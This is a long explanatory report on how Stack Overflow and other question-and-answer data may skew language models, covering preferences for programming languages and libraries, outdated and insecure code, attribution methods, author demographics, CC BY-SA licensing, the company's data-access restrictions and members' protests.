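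The researchers also trained a smaller Qwen model further on public MoonBit code from 262 GitHub projects. Its pass rate on a set of 154 simpler tasks rose from 8.2% to 36.8%. This is good evidence that a shortage of training text causes part of the weakness. But the added text was all code, so the experiment can't show whether forum threads would have helped.

Gaps between languages can look much larger in other tests. In *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants*, Gu, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested five models on 3,011 LeetCode problems in nine languages. DeepSeek-V3 solved 79.8% in Python, 24.3% in Erlang and 20.8% in Racket. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved none in Erlang, and nearly all its Erlang programs failed to compile. Because 765 of the problems were easy, a score of zero suggests a mechanical fault, such as a program header that LeetCode rejects, as well as a lack of knowledge.

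Neither study can separate the effect of forum text from that of code, because a programming language with many GitHub projects usually has many Stack Overflow questions too. Han and colleagues found a shift in questions after ChatGPT's release, which fits the idea that models help most with well-covered languages, but their finding is about what people asked rather than what models got right.

A shortage of training text also matters less when a model can use tools. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and three other models on 80 problems in each of five deliberately awkward programming languages, including Brainfuck, which has only eight commands. The top models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript, but the best result in any of the awkward languages was 11.2%, even with the documentation in the prompt and several attempts.

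Coding agents then did far better on the same benchmark. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming* reports that GPT-5.4 solved an average of 99.7% of the problems in four of these languages, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%. Metaprogramming is writing a program that produces another program, so an agent can do much of the work in a language it writes well. Weaker agents gained less, and Kimi K2.5 averaged 11.3%.

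### Python and well-known libraries

A model that knows several programming languages can still choose the same one nearly every time. Twist, Harman and colleagues tested eight models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025). When the prompt didn't name a language, the models used Python for 90–97% of benchmark tasks.

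The researchers then described five projects for which Python is a poor choice, such as a trading system that has to respond very quickly. Python was still the most common choice in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project (58%), and no model used Rust, a language designed for fast and safe programs. When the researchers asked each model to recommend a language for each project, its top recommendation matched the language it used most in only seven of the 40 cases. The models could therefore often name a more suitable language than the one they used.

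Stack Overflow's mix of languages doesn't explain this well. In Ghimire and Gupta's data on people who post about several languages, JavaScript was more common than Python. GitHub's mix doesn't explain it either, because Python has only slightly more projects there than Java. Twist and colleagues suspect that developers include extra Python in the training text or encourage its use in later training.

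The way a model picks its words can also exaggerate a modest lead. Suppose a model gives Python a probability of 50%, JavaScript 30% and Java 20%. A setting called the temperature, T, raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales them to add up to 100%. At a temperature of 1, Python stays at 50%. At 0.6, it rises to 61%:

0.5^(1/0.6) / (0.5^(1/0.6) + 0.3^(1/0.6) + 0.2^(1/0.6)) ≈ 0.61

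If the model always picked the most likely option, it would use Python every time. Its output can therefore be much less varied than the training text, even if the preference came from that text.

The models also favored established Python libraries. When asked for a web server, they used Flask, released in 2010, in 88% of responses and FastAPI, released in 2018, in 9%. They used NumPy, a library for numerical work, in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution didn't use it. The prompt's instruction to use an external library could have encouraged unnecessary imports, but other wordings produced similar preferences.

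Each model used 32 to 39 different libraries across 525 tasks, and the reference solutions used 34. The small number of libraries therefore mostly reflects the tasks, and the models' unnecessary use of NumPy is better evidence of a skew.

Popular libraries also have practical advantages. They usually have better documentation, and there is no doubt that they exist. *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?* (2025) tested models on Stack Overflow questions and found that they occasionally imported libraries that the researchers couldn't clearly identify. In a test of ChatGPT, *A Comprehensive Framework for Evaluating API-oriented Code Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) found that incorrect functions were more common for less popular packages, with a correlation of −0.43.

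Coding agents appear to use a wider range of libraries. Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 26,760 pull requests that five agents had submitted to GitHub projects. The agents imported 3,988 external libraries, but only 345 of the pull requests (1.3%) added a library that the project didn't already have, so in most cases the project's maintainers had presumably already chosen the library. The study is therefore good evidence that agents can work with many libraries, but much weaker evidence that they would choose them for a new project.

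A preference for familiar tools could do the most harm in new projects. Gu and colleagues had coding assistants based on Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 build each of 17 applications with six different combinations of tools. Popular combinations usually worked within one to three attempts, while some newer ones needed more than five or never worked. A developer who switches to the popular tools after such failures will add to the public code and questions about them. However, the newest combination also used Rust, whose strict compiler rejects many programs that other languages would run, so the combinations differed in more than popularity.

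### Outdated functions and new questions

Models also recommend functions that a library's developers have marked as outdated. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) cites earlier tests on eight Python libraries in which 25% to 38% of the functions models used were outdated. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) gives a figure of 37.4% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5, from the first years of ChatGPT.

Such rates depend on the prompts. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) concentrates on cases where a model consistently uses the outdated function. This makes sense for testing a fix, but it would exaggerate how often users see the problem. Developers can also correct the output without retraining the model. One method, ReplaceAPI, checks the model's code against a list of outdated functions. When it finds one, it deletes the code from that point on, inserts the replacement and has the model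 continue. The list needs regular updates, and the extra step slows the model down.

Users with old software sometimes need an old function. *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025) tests whether models can write Python for a particular version of a library, and *When LLMs Lag Behind* reports a success rate of 48–51% for leading models. In one case, a coding assistant failed a task involving a mathematical function that only newer versions of a library include, even though it could search the web. Old Stack Overflow answers could help with such tasks if the training text kept their dates and version numbers.

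The age of the posts is a plausible cause of outdated advice, but public code has the same problem. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* cites a finding that programmers eventually replace only 22% of the outdated functions in their code. Training data taken only from GitHub would therefore still contain many old functions. Researchers could try to tell the sources apart by testing models on cases where the two differ, such as the Hadoop answer that still has code the project corrected in 2014. A model that kept producing the old version might have learned it from Stack Overflow, though it could also have learned it from copies on other sites.

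Another way to study age is to compare how well a model answers questions posted before and after its training cut-off, the date when its developers stopped collecting text. In *StackEval* (2024), Shah, Genc and Araci built one test from older Stack Overflow questions and another from the newest ones. They worked at Prosus, which bought Stack Overflow in 2021. The top models did well on the older questions and worse on the new ones, according to a summary in *Domain Specific Benchmarks for Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025).

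*Beyond Code Snippets* (Alebachew, Vaishampayan and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar drop using Stack Overflow questions about Java projects. Two language models scored each answer from 1 to 10 by comparing it with the accepted answer.

| Model | Questions before the cut-off | Questions after the cut-off | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.59 | 5.44 | −1.15 |
| GPT-4o | 6.97 | 5.97 | −1.00 |

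Alebachew and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised many of the older answers. Some of the drop probably has another cause, since questions on the site had become harder by 2024 and 2025, when the later ones were posted. The cut-off dates are also uncertain. The study used June 2024 for GPT-4o, but Giagnorio and colleagues give October 2023. If the earlier date is right, some of the "before" questions were also new to the model, and the effect of having seen a question could be larger than the study found.

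A second model with a later cut-off would help to separate difficulty from memory. Take an invented example in which model A has seen only the old questions and model B has seen both sets. A's average falls from 6.6 on the old questions to 5.4 on the new ones, while B's falls from 7.0 to 6.6. If the new questions are equally hard for both models, difficulty explains B's fall of 0.4 points, and the remaining 0.8 points of A's fall come from not having seen the text:

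(6.6 − 5.4) − (7.0 − 6.6) = 0.8

This comparison still couldn't show whether B had learned from the Stack Overflow thread itself or from newer manuals and code.

Models whose training text is public allow a more direct check. EleutherAI trained its Pythia models on the Pile, which contains nothing written after 2020. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) measured how well one of these models predicted questions posted between July 2024 and July 2025. A question about LangGraph, a newer tool for building AI agents, was among the 5% hardest to predict, with a perplexity of 62.8. Questions about Python arrays and basic web-server settings were among the easiest. Tutorials and documentation also cover those subjects heavily, so the model may not have learned them from question-and-answer sites. Predicting a question is also easier than answering it.

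The age of the material makes little difference for some tasks. *Merged, but Did It Fix the Issue?* (2026) tested whether models could match problem reports on GitHub with the code changes that fixed them. Accuracy differed by at most 3.2 percentage points between reports from before and after August 2025, and every model did at least as well on the 165 reports from 2026. The task mainly requires a model to read the report and the possible fixes carefully, so it may need little knowledge from its training text.

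### Insecure code

Ordinary programming tests can miss insecure code, so *Can ChatGPT replace StackOverflow?* (2023) checked whether models' answers to real coding questions used functions correctly. It warned that models were getting better at writing code that runs, but that the code's reliability was getting little attention. Comparisons with Llama, Meta's model, can mislead because most of its answers contained no code and so couldn't misuse functions.

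Models might have learned such mistakes from Stack Overflow posts, where ExampleCheck found many of them, or from tutorials or public code.

Scoring methods can hide the problem further. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* compared answers from ChatGPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2, both from 2023 or earlier, with the accepted answers to the same questions. It converted each answer into a list of numbers and measured how closely the lists matched. The models did well in most subjects but had more trouble with frameworks and libraries. However, if an accepted answer switches off a security check, a model that does the same will score higher on this measure than one that fixes the connection safely. Kabir and colleagues avoided this by checking the facts in ChatGPT's answers, but their study is also now mainly of historical interest.

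Researchers could give a current model questions that already have answers on Stack Overflow and run the same security checks on both sets of code. The overall error rates would show which source is safer. To learn whether the model had picked up the site's mistakes, they would need to check whether both failed on the same questions. Suppose 45% of the posts are insecure, as in Chen and colleagues' Java sample, and 30% of the model's answers are. If the failures were unrelated, both would be insecure on about 13.5% of questions (0.45 × 0.30). An overlap of 25% would be reason to suspect that the model had learned the mistakes from the site.

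Many programmers take the same unsafe shortcut on some problems, so even a large overlap wouldn't prove that the model learned it from the post. It would be stronger evidence if the model also repeated arbitrary details of the post, such as an odd variable name or an unnecessary line.

### Tracing an answer to its source

Alebachew and colleagues noticed that several of the model's answers closely matched the accepted ones on Stack Overflow. In one, the model repeated the advice to replace Java's `int` type with `Integer`. In another, about a testing tool called WireMock, it used the phrase "Stateful Behaviour".

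These matches are weaker evidence than they seem. Changing `int` to `Integer` is a standard fix for a common Java problem, and "Stateful Behaviour" is a heading in WireMock's own documentation. Scores also fell when the researchers told the models to ignore prior knowledge and rely only on the project's code, but that instruction excludes everything a model has learned from manuals and other projects, as well as any memorised threads.

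When developers publish the training text, as with Pythia and the OLMo models, anyone can search it for an exact passage. A long match that includes an unusual mistake is strong evidence that the model was trained on that wording. If the passage appears in a Stack Overflow thread, ten copies of the thread and a GitHub project, the search can't show which source influenced the model. It also misses ideas that the model's output expresses in different words.

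Other methods estimate how much each training document affected an answer. They use gradients, which are lists of numbers describing how a small change to each of a model's parameters would change its loss. Suppose g is the gradient for the answer and h is the gradient for a training document. After one small training step of size η on that document, the loss on the answer changes by roughly:

−η × (g · h)

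Here g · h means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the results. In a toy model with two parameters, if g is (2, 1) and h is (1, 1), then g · h is 3. With a step size of 0.01, the loss falls by 0.03, so the document makes the answer more likely. For a document with the gradient (−1, 1), g · h would be −1, so the loss would rise by 0.01 and the answer would become less likely.

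Real models have billions of parameters and learn from billions of documents, so researchers have to simplify these calculations. The estimates also handle repetition poorly. If a model learns the same habit from 1,000 documents, removing any one of them would change almost nothing, even though the habit came from the whole group. A study of Stack Overflow as a source would do better to add up the estimates for all its threads and compare the total with that for a similar amount of code or documentation.

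### Authors, countries and languages

The same methods could in principle link a model's opinions, dialect or assumptions about its user to the people who wrote part of its training text. None of the tests above does this for question-and-answer sites. A researcher could send a model the same question under different names or in different dialects and compare the replies. Differences would show that the model treats some users differently from others, but it could have learned to do so from many sources.

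It is tempting to reason that most Stack Overflow authors are men, so a model trained on their answers must be biased towards men. That doesn't follow, because an imbalance among authors changes the text only if the groups write differently. For any feature of the writing, the size of the skew is:

(group's share of the text − its share of the target population) × (how often the group's text has the feature − how often other people's text has it)

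Suppose men make up 75% of programmers but write 90% of the answers, and that 30% of men's answers are curt, compared with 20% of women's. The skew in curtness is then 0.15 × 10, or 1.5 percentage points. It would be zero if men and women were equally curt. Amendola and colleagues found that men and women give similarly good answers, which suggests that the skew in correctness, at least, is small.

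An author's country can affect answers much more than gender does. Suppose Americans are also overrepresented by 15 percentage points, and that 95% of their answers about dismissal from a job assume American law, compared with 5% of everyone else's. The share of answers that assume American law is then too high by 0.15 × 90, or 13.5 points. It is therefore more plausible that models pick up national assumptions about law, food or work than gender differences in Python answers.

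This calculation covers only how people answer. If a group is missing from the site, its questions may be missing too, which leaves gaps in the topics covered even if everyone writes the same way. A model might then give equally polite and accurate answers to men and women but have learned less about a problem that mostly affects women.

A real skew in the posts may not show in a trained model, because the rest of training can mask it. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* found that ChatGPT's answers were more neutral in tone than LLaMA-2's more positive answers to the same questions. Developers train models to reply in a particular style, so a model's tone may reflect its developer's choices more than the tone of forum posts.

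It is similarly hard to tell whether forum text contributes to performance gaps between human languages. Han and colleagues cite several studies in which models did much worse in languages with little training text than in English. Stack Overflow's English-only main site could contribute to that gap, but English also dominates much of the rest of the web, so removing the forum text might make no measurable difference.

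### The evidence for each skew

In the table below, "experimental" means that researchers changed the training text and the model changed with it. "Correlational" means that a skew appears in both the text and the model. "Absent" means that no test or experiment discussed so far measured the link, so models may still have the skew.

The skew toward longer answers is the only one with experimental evidence from question-and-answer data. Singhal and colleagues found it in models trained using Stack Exchange votes and also with other preference data, so it isn't unique to the site. The experimental evidence on age comes from Longpre and colleagues, who varied the year of the web pages in the training text.

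| Skew in the model | Evidence that training data in general causes it | Evidence that question-and-answer data causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answers | Experimental | Experimental, for votes used as preference data |
| Weaker results in rare programming languages | Experimental, for GitHub code | Correlational |
| Preference for Python | Correlational | Correlational, and weak because JavaScript is more common in the posts |
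| Preference for well-known libraries | Correlational | Correlational |
| Weaker results on newer material | Experimental, for web pages | Correlational |
| Use of outdated functions | Correlational | Correlational |
| Misuse of functions | Correlational | Correlational |
| Security flaws copied from posts | Absent | Absent |
| Weaker results in less common human languages | Correlational | Absent |
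| Bias from the gender of authors | Absent | Absent |
| Assumptions from authors' countries or cultures | Absent | Absent |

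## Licences, contracts and consent

Researchers need to know who wrote each post and when if they are to link a model's tendencies to particular groups of authors. Whether a training set keeps that information depends partly on how its compilers got the posts and what terms they had to accept. Stack Exchange members keep the copyright in their posts but license them to everyone, so anyone who follows the licence's conditions can copy them without asking.

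### What members agree to

The licence is Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike, or CC BY-SA, one of several ready-made licences from the non-profit Creative Commons. In *The data dump diversion*, former employee jlericson (2023) explains that people may share and adapt the posts, even for profit. They must credit the authors, release anything they derive from the posts under the same licence and add no other restrictions. A publisher could sell a book of Stack Exchange answers but couldn't forbid buyers from copying it.

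In *Attribution Required* (2009), Stack Overflow complained that some websites were already republishing posts without proper credit. In *Stack Exchange CC data now hosted by the Internet Archive* (2014), it said that credit meant identifying Stack Exchange as the source, linking to the original post, naming its authors and linking to their profiles. A web page can easily do all this, but a model stores what it has learned as billions of numbers, with no obvious place for an author's name.

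The version of the CC BY-SA licence that applies to a Stack Overflow post depends on when it was posted. According to Stack Overflow's *What is the license for the content I post?*, version 2.5 covers posts from before 8 April 2011, version 3.0 covers those from then up to 1 May 2018, and version 4.0 covers everything since. In 2019, Ellis announced in *Stack Exchange and Stack Overflow have moved to CC BY-SA 4.0* that version 4.0 would apply to all content, but the help page now lists older posts under the older versions.

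Each edit is covered by the licence version in force on the day it was made. In the date thread, the hand-written code from 2012 is under version 3.0. If somebody corrected a typo in 2020, the corrected answer is under 4.0. If a dataset leaves out dates, its users therefore also can't tell which licence version applies.

### Whether the licence binds a model

A developer could breach the licence at three points: when copying posts into a dataset, when releasing a model trained on them, and when the model gives an answer. Anyone who publishes a dataset can include the authors' names and keep the same licence. It is less clear whether a model counts as an adaptation of the posts. If it does, share-alike would require a developer who releases it to use CC BY-SA. The case for crediting an author is strongest when a model repeats a post nearly word for word, and much weaker when it writes its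 own code to parse a date.

Staff and members argued on Meta Stack Exchange in December 2024 about whether the licence's conditions apply to model training. A staff member wrote that anyone who relies on the licence's permission to train a model has to follow its conditions. Members replied that training may be fair use, an exception in American copyright law that lets people use protected work without permission. One compared training to building a search index, which also requires copying a text without republishing it.

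These positions are compatible, because version 4.0 of the licence doesn't apply where a copyright exception allows the use. The disagreement is over whether training needs permission at all. The company's managers seemed unsure. jlericson quotes a 2023 message in which its vice president of community told staff that AI developers were violating "the spirit (if not the letter)" of the licence.

In 2025, courts considered whether developers can train models on copyrighted work without permission, in cases about books, songs and pictures. In June, two federal judges in California found that Anthropic's and Meta's training on books was fair use. The judge in Anthropic's case did not extend that finding to the pirated copies the company had kept in a library, and the judge in Meta's case suggested that better evidence of lost sales could change the result. The US Copyright Office had concluded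 in a draft report in May that some training would be fair use and some would not.

In November 2025, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised, while a London court held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of its training pictures. Under the Munich court's reasoning, a model that can reproduce a long Stack Overflow answer might contain a copy of it. The American rulings suggest that developers in the United States may not need the licence, at least for training. All of these were first-instance decisions about works with no open licence, so they don't settle how share-alike applies to a model.

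The European Union also lets people copy text for automated analysis unless the rights holder has opted out. Stack Overflow's members own the copyright in their posts, so it is unclear whether the company could opt out for them.

### From an open dump to a tick box

For years, anyone could in practice download everything. Stack Exchange released its first data dumps in 2009 and later moved them to the Internet Archive, a non-profit library that doesn't require people to log in.

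On 28 March 2023, the company's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, had the uploads switched off. The database engineer who carried out the order, who uses the name AMtwo online, has published part of their conversation. Chandrasekar asked whether the company knew who was downloading the files, and the engineer said it didn't. The next month, Chandrasekar told *Wired* that AI developers should pay communities for their data.

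Members noticed in June that the latest dump was missing. The chief technology officer said the company had stopped it while working out how to prevent misuse by AI developers. The company restored it after complaints. jlericson pointed out that the pause came too late to affect ChatGPT, whose training data then ended in September 2021, and that developers could still crawl the site for posts. Restricting the dump mainly limits access to newer posts, which are already scarce.

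Moderators went on strike that June because the company had overturned the ban on AI-generated answers without consulting them, according to *Productivity Gain, Community Strain* (Scholtz, Griva and colleagues, 2026). In a letter, 125 moderators said they would stop closing posts and handling members' reports of problems. The number of questions closed dipped during the strike, which ended in August after the company and the moderators' representatives negotiated a settlement, according to comments on Meta Stack Exchange. Posts from that summer were checked less than usual when they first appeared, so anyone training on them has reason to filter them more carefully.

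Stack Exchange announced agreements with Google in February 2024 and OpenAI in May. In July, it said it would stop uploading its data dump to the Internet Archive and offer it only to logged-in members. Stack Exchange's *Timeline for Announcing a change to the data-dump process* includes members' objections to the first draft of the new conditions, which banned passing the file on without permission. One member calculated that downloading the whole network's data would require filling in 364 separate forms.

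The revised conditions dropped the ban on sharing. According to heise's *Stack Exchange restricts data access for generative AI*, people had to state that the file was for their own use and for projects that didn't include training a large language model. If they distributed it for such training, the company could refuse them future downloads.

Members objected that CC BY-SA forbids extra restrictions. The company could reply that the penalty only limits whom it serves in future and doesn't affect anyone's rights to posts they already have. But a person who loses access for doing something the licence allows might see little difference between the penalty and an extra restriction.

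That December, the company also changed the file that tells crawlers which pages they may visit. The file now allows only crawlers on a list of verified bots kept by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. A staff member wrote on Meta Stack Exchange that about 25% of requests to Stack Overflow in one hour (984,000 of 3.88 million) had come from unverified bots. Members replied that crawlers can ignore the file, so it would keep out only honest ones, such as those of small search engines. Staff said they would also use other ways of detecting and blocking bots.

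### The terms now

In December 2025, Stack Exchange's instructions in *Data dumps* still told members to tick a box affirming that they didn't intend to use the file to train language models. Volunteers download the files and upload them again for everyone, as in Stack Exchange Community's *Stack Exchange Data Dump 2025-12-31* (2025). In April 2026, the company was still selling OverflowAPI, a subscription service that continuously supplies new posts, with feedback from users and moderators.

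| Route to the posts | Who can use it | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Official dump | Logged-in members, one site at a time | A statement that they won't use it to train a language model |
| Volunteers' copy | Anyone | The posts' CC BY-SA licence |
| Crawling | Crawlers on Cloudflare's list | The company objects to training without attribution |
| OverflowAPI | Paying customers | A commitment to give attribution |

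The data also differs between routes. The volunteers say that the company has added fabricated records to its official dumps, starting with the one from June 2025, though they hadn't found any in the December dump. They have published a list of known patterns so that people can filter these records out. The records could help the company trace a leaked file, but a researcher who missed them would count fabricated posts as real ones.

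Stack Overflow's *Defining socially responsible AI* (2024) requires paying customers to give credit by having their products link to the most relevant posts that influenced an answer. A chatbot that searches the site before replying can do this by linking to the pages it opened. A model that answers from its training usually can't, because it is still hard to trace an answer to particular training documents. A chatbot could add a link to a similar thread afterwards, but that wouldn't prove the thread had influenced the answer.

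### Members who objected

After the OpenAI announcement, some members deleted their answers or replaced them with gibberish. Stack Overflow suspended their accounts, citing terms under which contributions are "perpetually and irrevocably licensed to Stack Overflow". ABC News' *AI is learning from what you said on Reddit* quotes Chandrasekar as saying that the protesters numbered in the "low hundreds", out of 100 million users.

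That comparison understates the protest, since most users never post. The effect on training data depends on how much the protesters had written. If 300 protesters had each written 32 posts, the average among members with at least five posts, their total would be 9,600, or about 0.02% of the site's 60 million posts. If each had written 2,000, the total would be 600,000, or 1%. Even 1% would be a small loss overall, but it could include most of the good answers about an unusual product.

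Much of the damage was probably temporary. Scholtz and colleagues found a spike in moderators restoring earlier versions of posts around the time of the announcement. A crawl made before a post was restored could still have saved the gibberish, and anyone compiling a dataset from it couldn't recover the original without the edit history.

The same researchers followed members' discussions from April 2023 to July 2025 and studied the responses to four company announcements, all of which had negative scores. The announcement of the Google agreement scored −459, and that of the OpenAI agreement scored −1,065 from about 56,000 views. The researchers analysed in detail the 81 of the 328 responses that came from active members with more than 1,000 reputation points.

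They sorted the complaints into five themes. Reactions were 98% negative on attribution, 99% negative on compensation and 84% negative on autonomy, a theme that included the lack of any way to opt out. Attitudes were also negative overall on trust and on representation in the company's decisions. In a comment with a net score of 314, one user asked what members would get for curating a large corporation's data.

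These percentages are better evidence of what the site's most committed members think than of what most members think. Only about 9% of active members have that much reputation, and people who are angry about an announcement are more likely to respond to it. The most committed members have written a disproportionate share of the site's highly voted answers, so the content changes more if they leave or withdraw their work than if the same number of other members do.

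The volunteer moderators of OpenAI's forum shared the concerns of Stack Overflow users. In *Solidarity Protest For the Stack Overflow community*, they asked OpenAI to explain how it used and credited those users' posts.

An opt-out would respect members' wishes, but it could also skew the data. Suppose 10% of answers recommend an older library, and their authors are twice as likely to refuse as everyone else. If 40% of them and 20% of the others refuse, the older library's share of the remaining answers falls to:

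(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.80) ≈ 7.7%

Whoever compiles the dataset could correct for this by giving the remaining answers about that library more weight, but they would need a record of how many answers are missing and what they were about.

### How the Common Pile checked licences

Kandpal and colleagues wanted the Common Pile to contain only text that anyone may use, change and share for any purpose. This standard allows CC BY-SA but rules out Creative Commons licences that ban commercial use or adaptations. The researchers acknowledge that people who chose an open licence may never have thought about AI training, but point out that most open licences allow use in media and formats that don't exist yet.

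Another corpus, KL3M, excludes text licensed under CC BY-SA and consists almost entirely of government documents. The choice of acceptable licences therefore determined whether forum members' posts appeared in it at all.

A bigger practical problem was what Kandpal and colleagues call licence laundering, where somebody republishes a work under a licence they had no right to give. The researchers included a source only if they were confident that the licence information came from the copyright holder, so they rejected a collection of posts from the technology forum Hacker News and a large set of YouTube transcripts. They also disregarded licences that cover only a collection, because a licence for a web corpus doesn't license the pages inside it.

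Stack Exchange passed Kandpal and colleagues' licence check because members agree to the site's licence when they post. But that check can't detect code that members copied from elsewhere without its original licence. Model-written answers are a similar problem. Kandpal and colleagues tried to avoid synthetic text, but they included posts from as late as December 2024, when members could already use language models to write answers.

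They started their copy of Stack Exchange with the volunteers' December 2024 upload, but found that files from the new download tool lacked many questions that were still on the site. They filled the gaps from the official July 2024 dumps. They note that the new system offers no file for closed sites such as the one for Windows Phone. A researcher who used only the newest official files would get a smaller sample, and might mistake the missing questions for a lack of interest in those subjects.

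Openly licensed text also covers different subjects from the web as a whole. Kandpal and colleagues trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each of several corpora. The model trained on the Common Pile, an openly licensed corpus, did best on two tests of academic and scientific knowledge, but on three tests of everyday common sense it did clearly worse than models trained on ordinary web text. One likely reason is that the corpus has little text from personal blogs or about hobbies and sports. Its mix of sources also differed in other ways, including a large amount of code, so licensing may not explain the whole gap.

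### Reddit, Quora and Zhihu

Stack Exchange's open licence is unusual. Members of Reddit, Quora and Zhihu also keep their copyright, but they license their posts to the company that runs the site rather than to the public. Anyone else generally needs permission or a copyright exception to copy the posts in bulk. Reddit began charging for large-scale access in 2023, which shut out some apps its members had made. It signed agreements with Google and OpenAI in 2024.

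A developer who uses only openly licensed text will have plenty of programming answers but almost none of the personal advice that people post on Quora or Zhihu. A developer who pays for access can add Reddit. One who crawls without permission may have text from all these sources, but has less reason to publish a list of them. Two corpora can represent different people because their compilers had different budgets and legal advice, even if the compilers wanted the same mix.

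### Names, contact details and deleted posts

Usernames, profile pictures and posts are public, according to Stack Exchange's *Privacy Policy*. People also put personal details in their posts, for example by pasting an error log that includes a customer's email address.

For the training version of the Common Pile, Kandpal and colleagues used software to replace email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (which identify devices on a network) with placeholders. A sentence that names a colleague and their employer would probably stay, because it is harder to recognise than these patterns.

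The clean-up can also remove useful text. In a question about setting up a home network, the answer may depend on the IP address. A software version such as 4.2.0.1 has the same form as an IP address, so a simple filter could delete the detail that shows whether the advice is out of date.

Deleting a post removes it from later dumps, but not from copies people already have. If a member deleted an answer in September 2024, the July dump would still contain it but the December dump would not. The Common Pile's method of filling gaps could then restore the answer, because a deleted answer looks the same as one the download tool missed. Someone compiling a dataset could avoid this by checking whether each missing post was still on the site.

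Removing an answer from a dataset doesn't change a model that has already trained on it. The developer would have to retrain the model without the answer or try to remove its influence from the existing model. Either way, the model would probably retain a fact that appears in many other posts.

### What a record of origins makes possible

Attribution requires the same details that researchers need to measure skew. A link to the original post leads to its date, tags, votes and edits, and the author's name shows which other posts came from the same person. If the Pile included this information for each document, anyone could count how many people wrote its Python answers. Without it, researchers would have to match the text against an old dump.

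| Information kept | What researchers could check or correct |
|---|---|
| Site and tags | Which subjects have too much or too little text |
| Author | Whether 2,000 answers came from 2,000 people or one |
| Date | Which answers predate ChatGPT or a change in the software |
| Software version or country | Whether advice is wrong or only right for some readers |
| Edit history | Whether the text is an original, a correction or a protest |
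| Licence and route | Which sources are missing because of cost or refusal |

Keeping authors' names in a dataset conflicts with protecting their privacy. Whoever compiles the dataset could replace each username with a random number, using the same number for all of that person's posts. Researchers could then measure what share of the posts came from the most active users without seeing any names, though somebody could still identify an author by searching for the text online.

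Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, though they have until August 2027 for models that were already on the market. The European Commission's template for the summary includes the names of large public datasets and the web domains that supplied the most crawled text, which for most developers means the top 10% of domains by amount of text collected.

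A summary could therefore confirm that a developer had crawled stackoverflow.com or zhihu.com. It wouldn't reveal the site's weight in the training mixture, because the template asks for the total amount of text only in very broad ranges. Developers must also say whether they have bought licences from rights holders, but they don't have to name the sellers, so the summary could omit posts from a paid service. The template also doesn't require the dates or authors of individual posts, which researchers would need to tell whether a model had learned from thousands of programmers or a few hundred.
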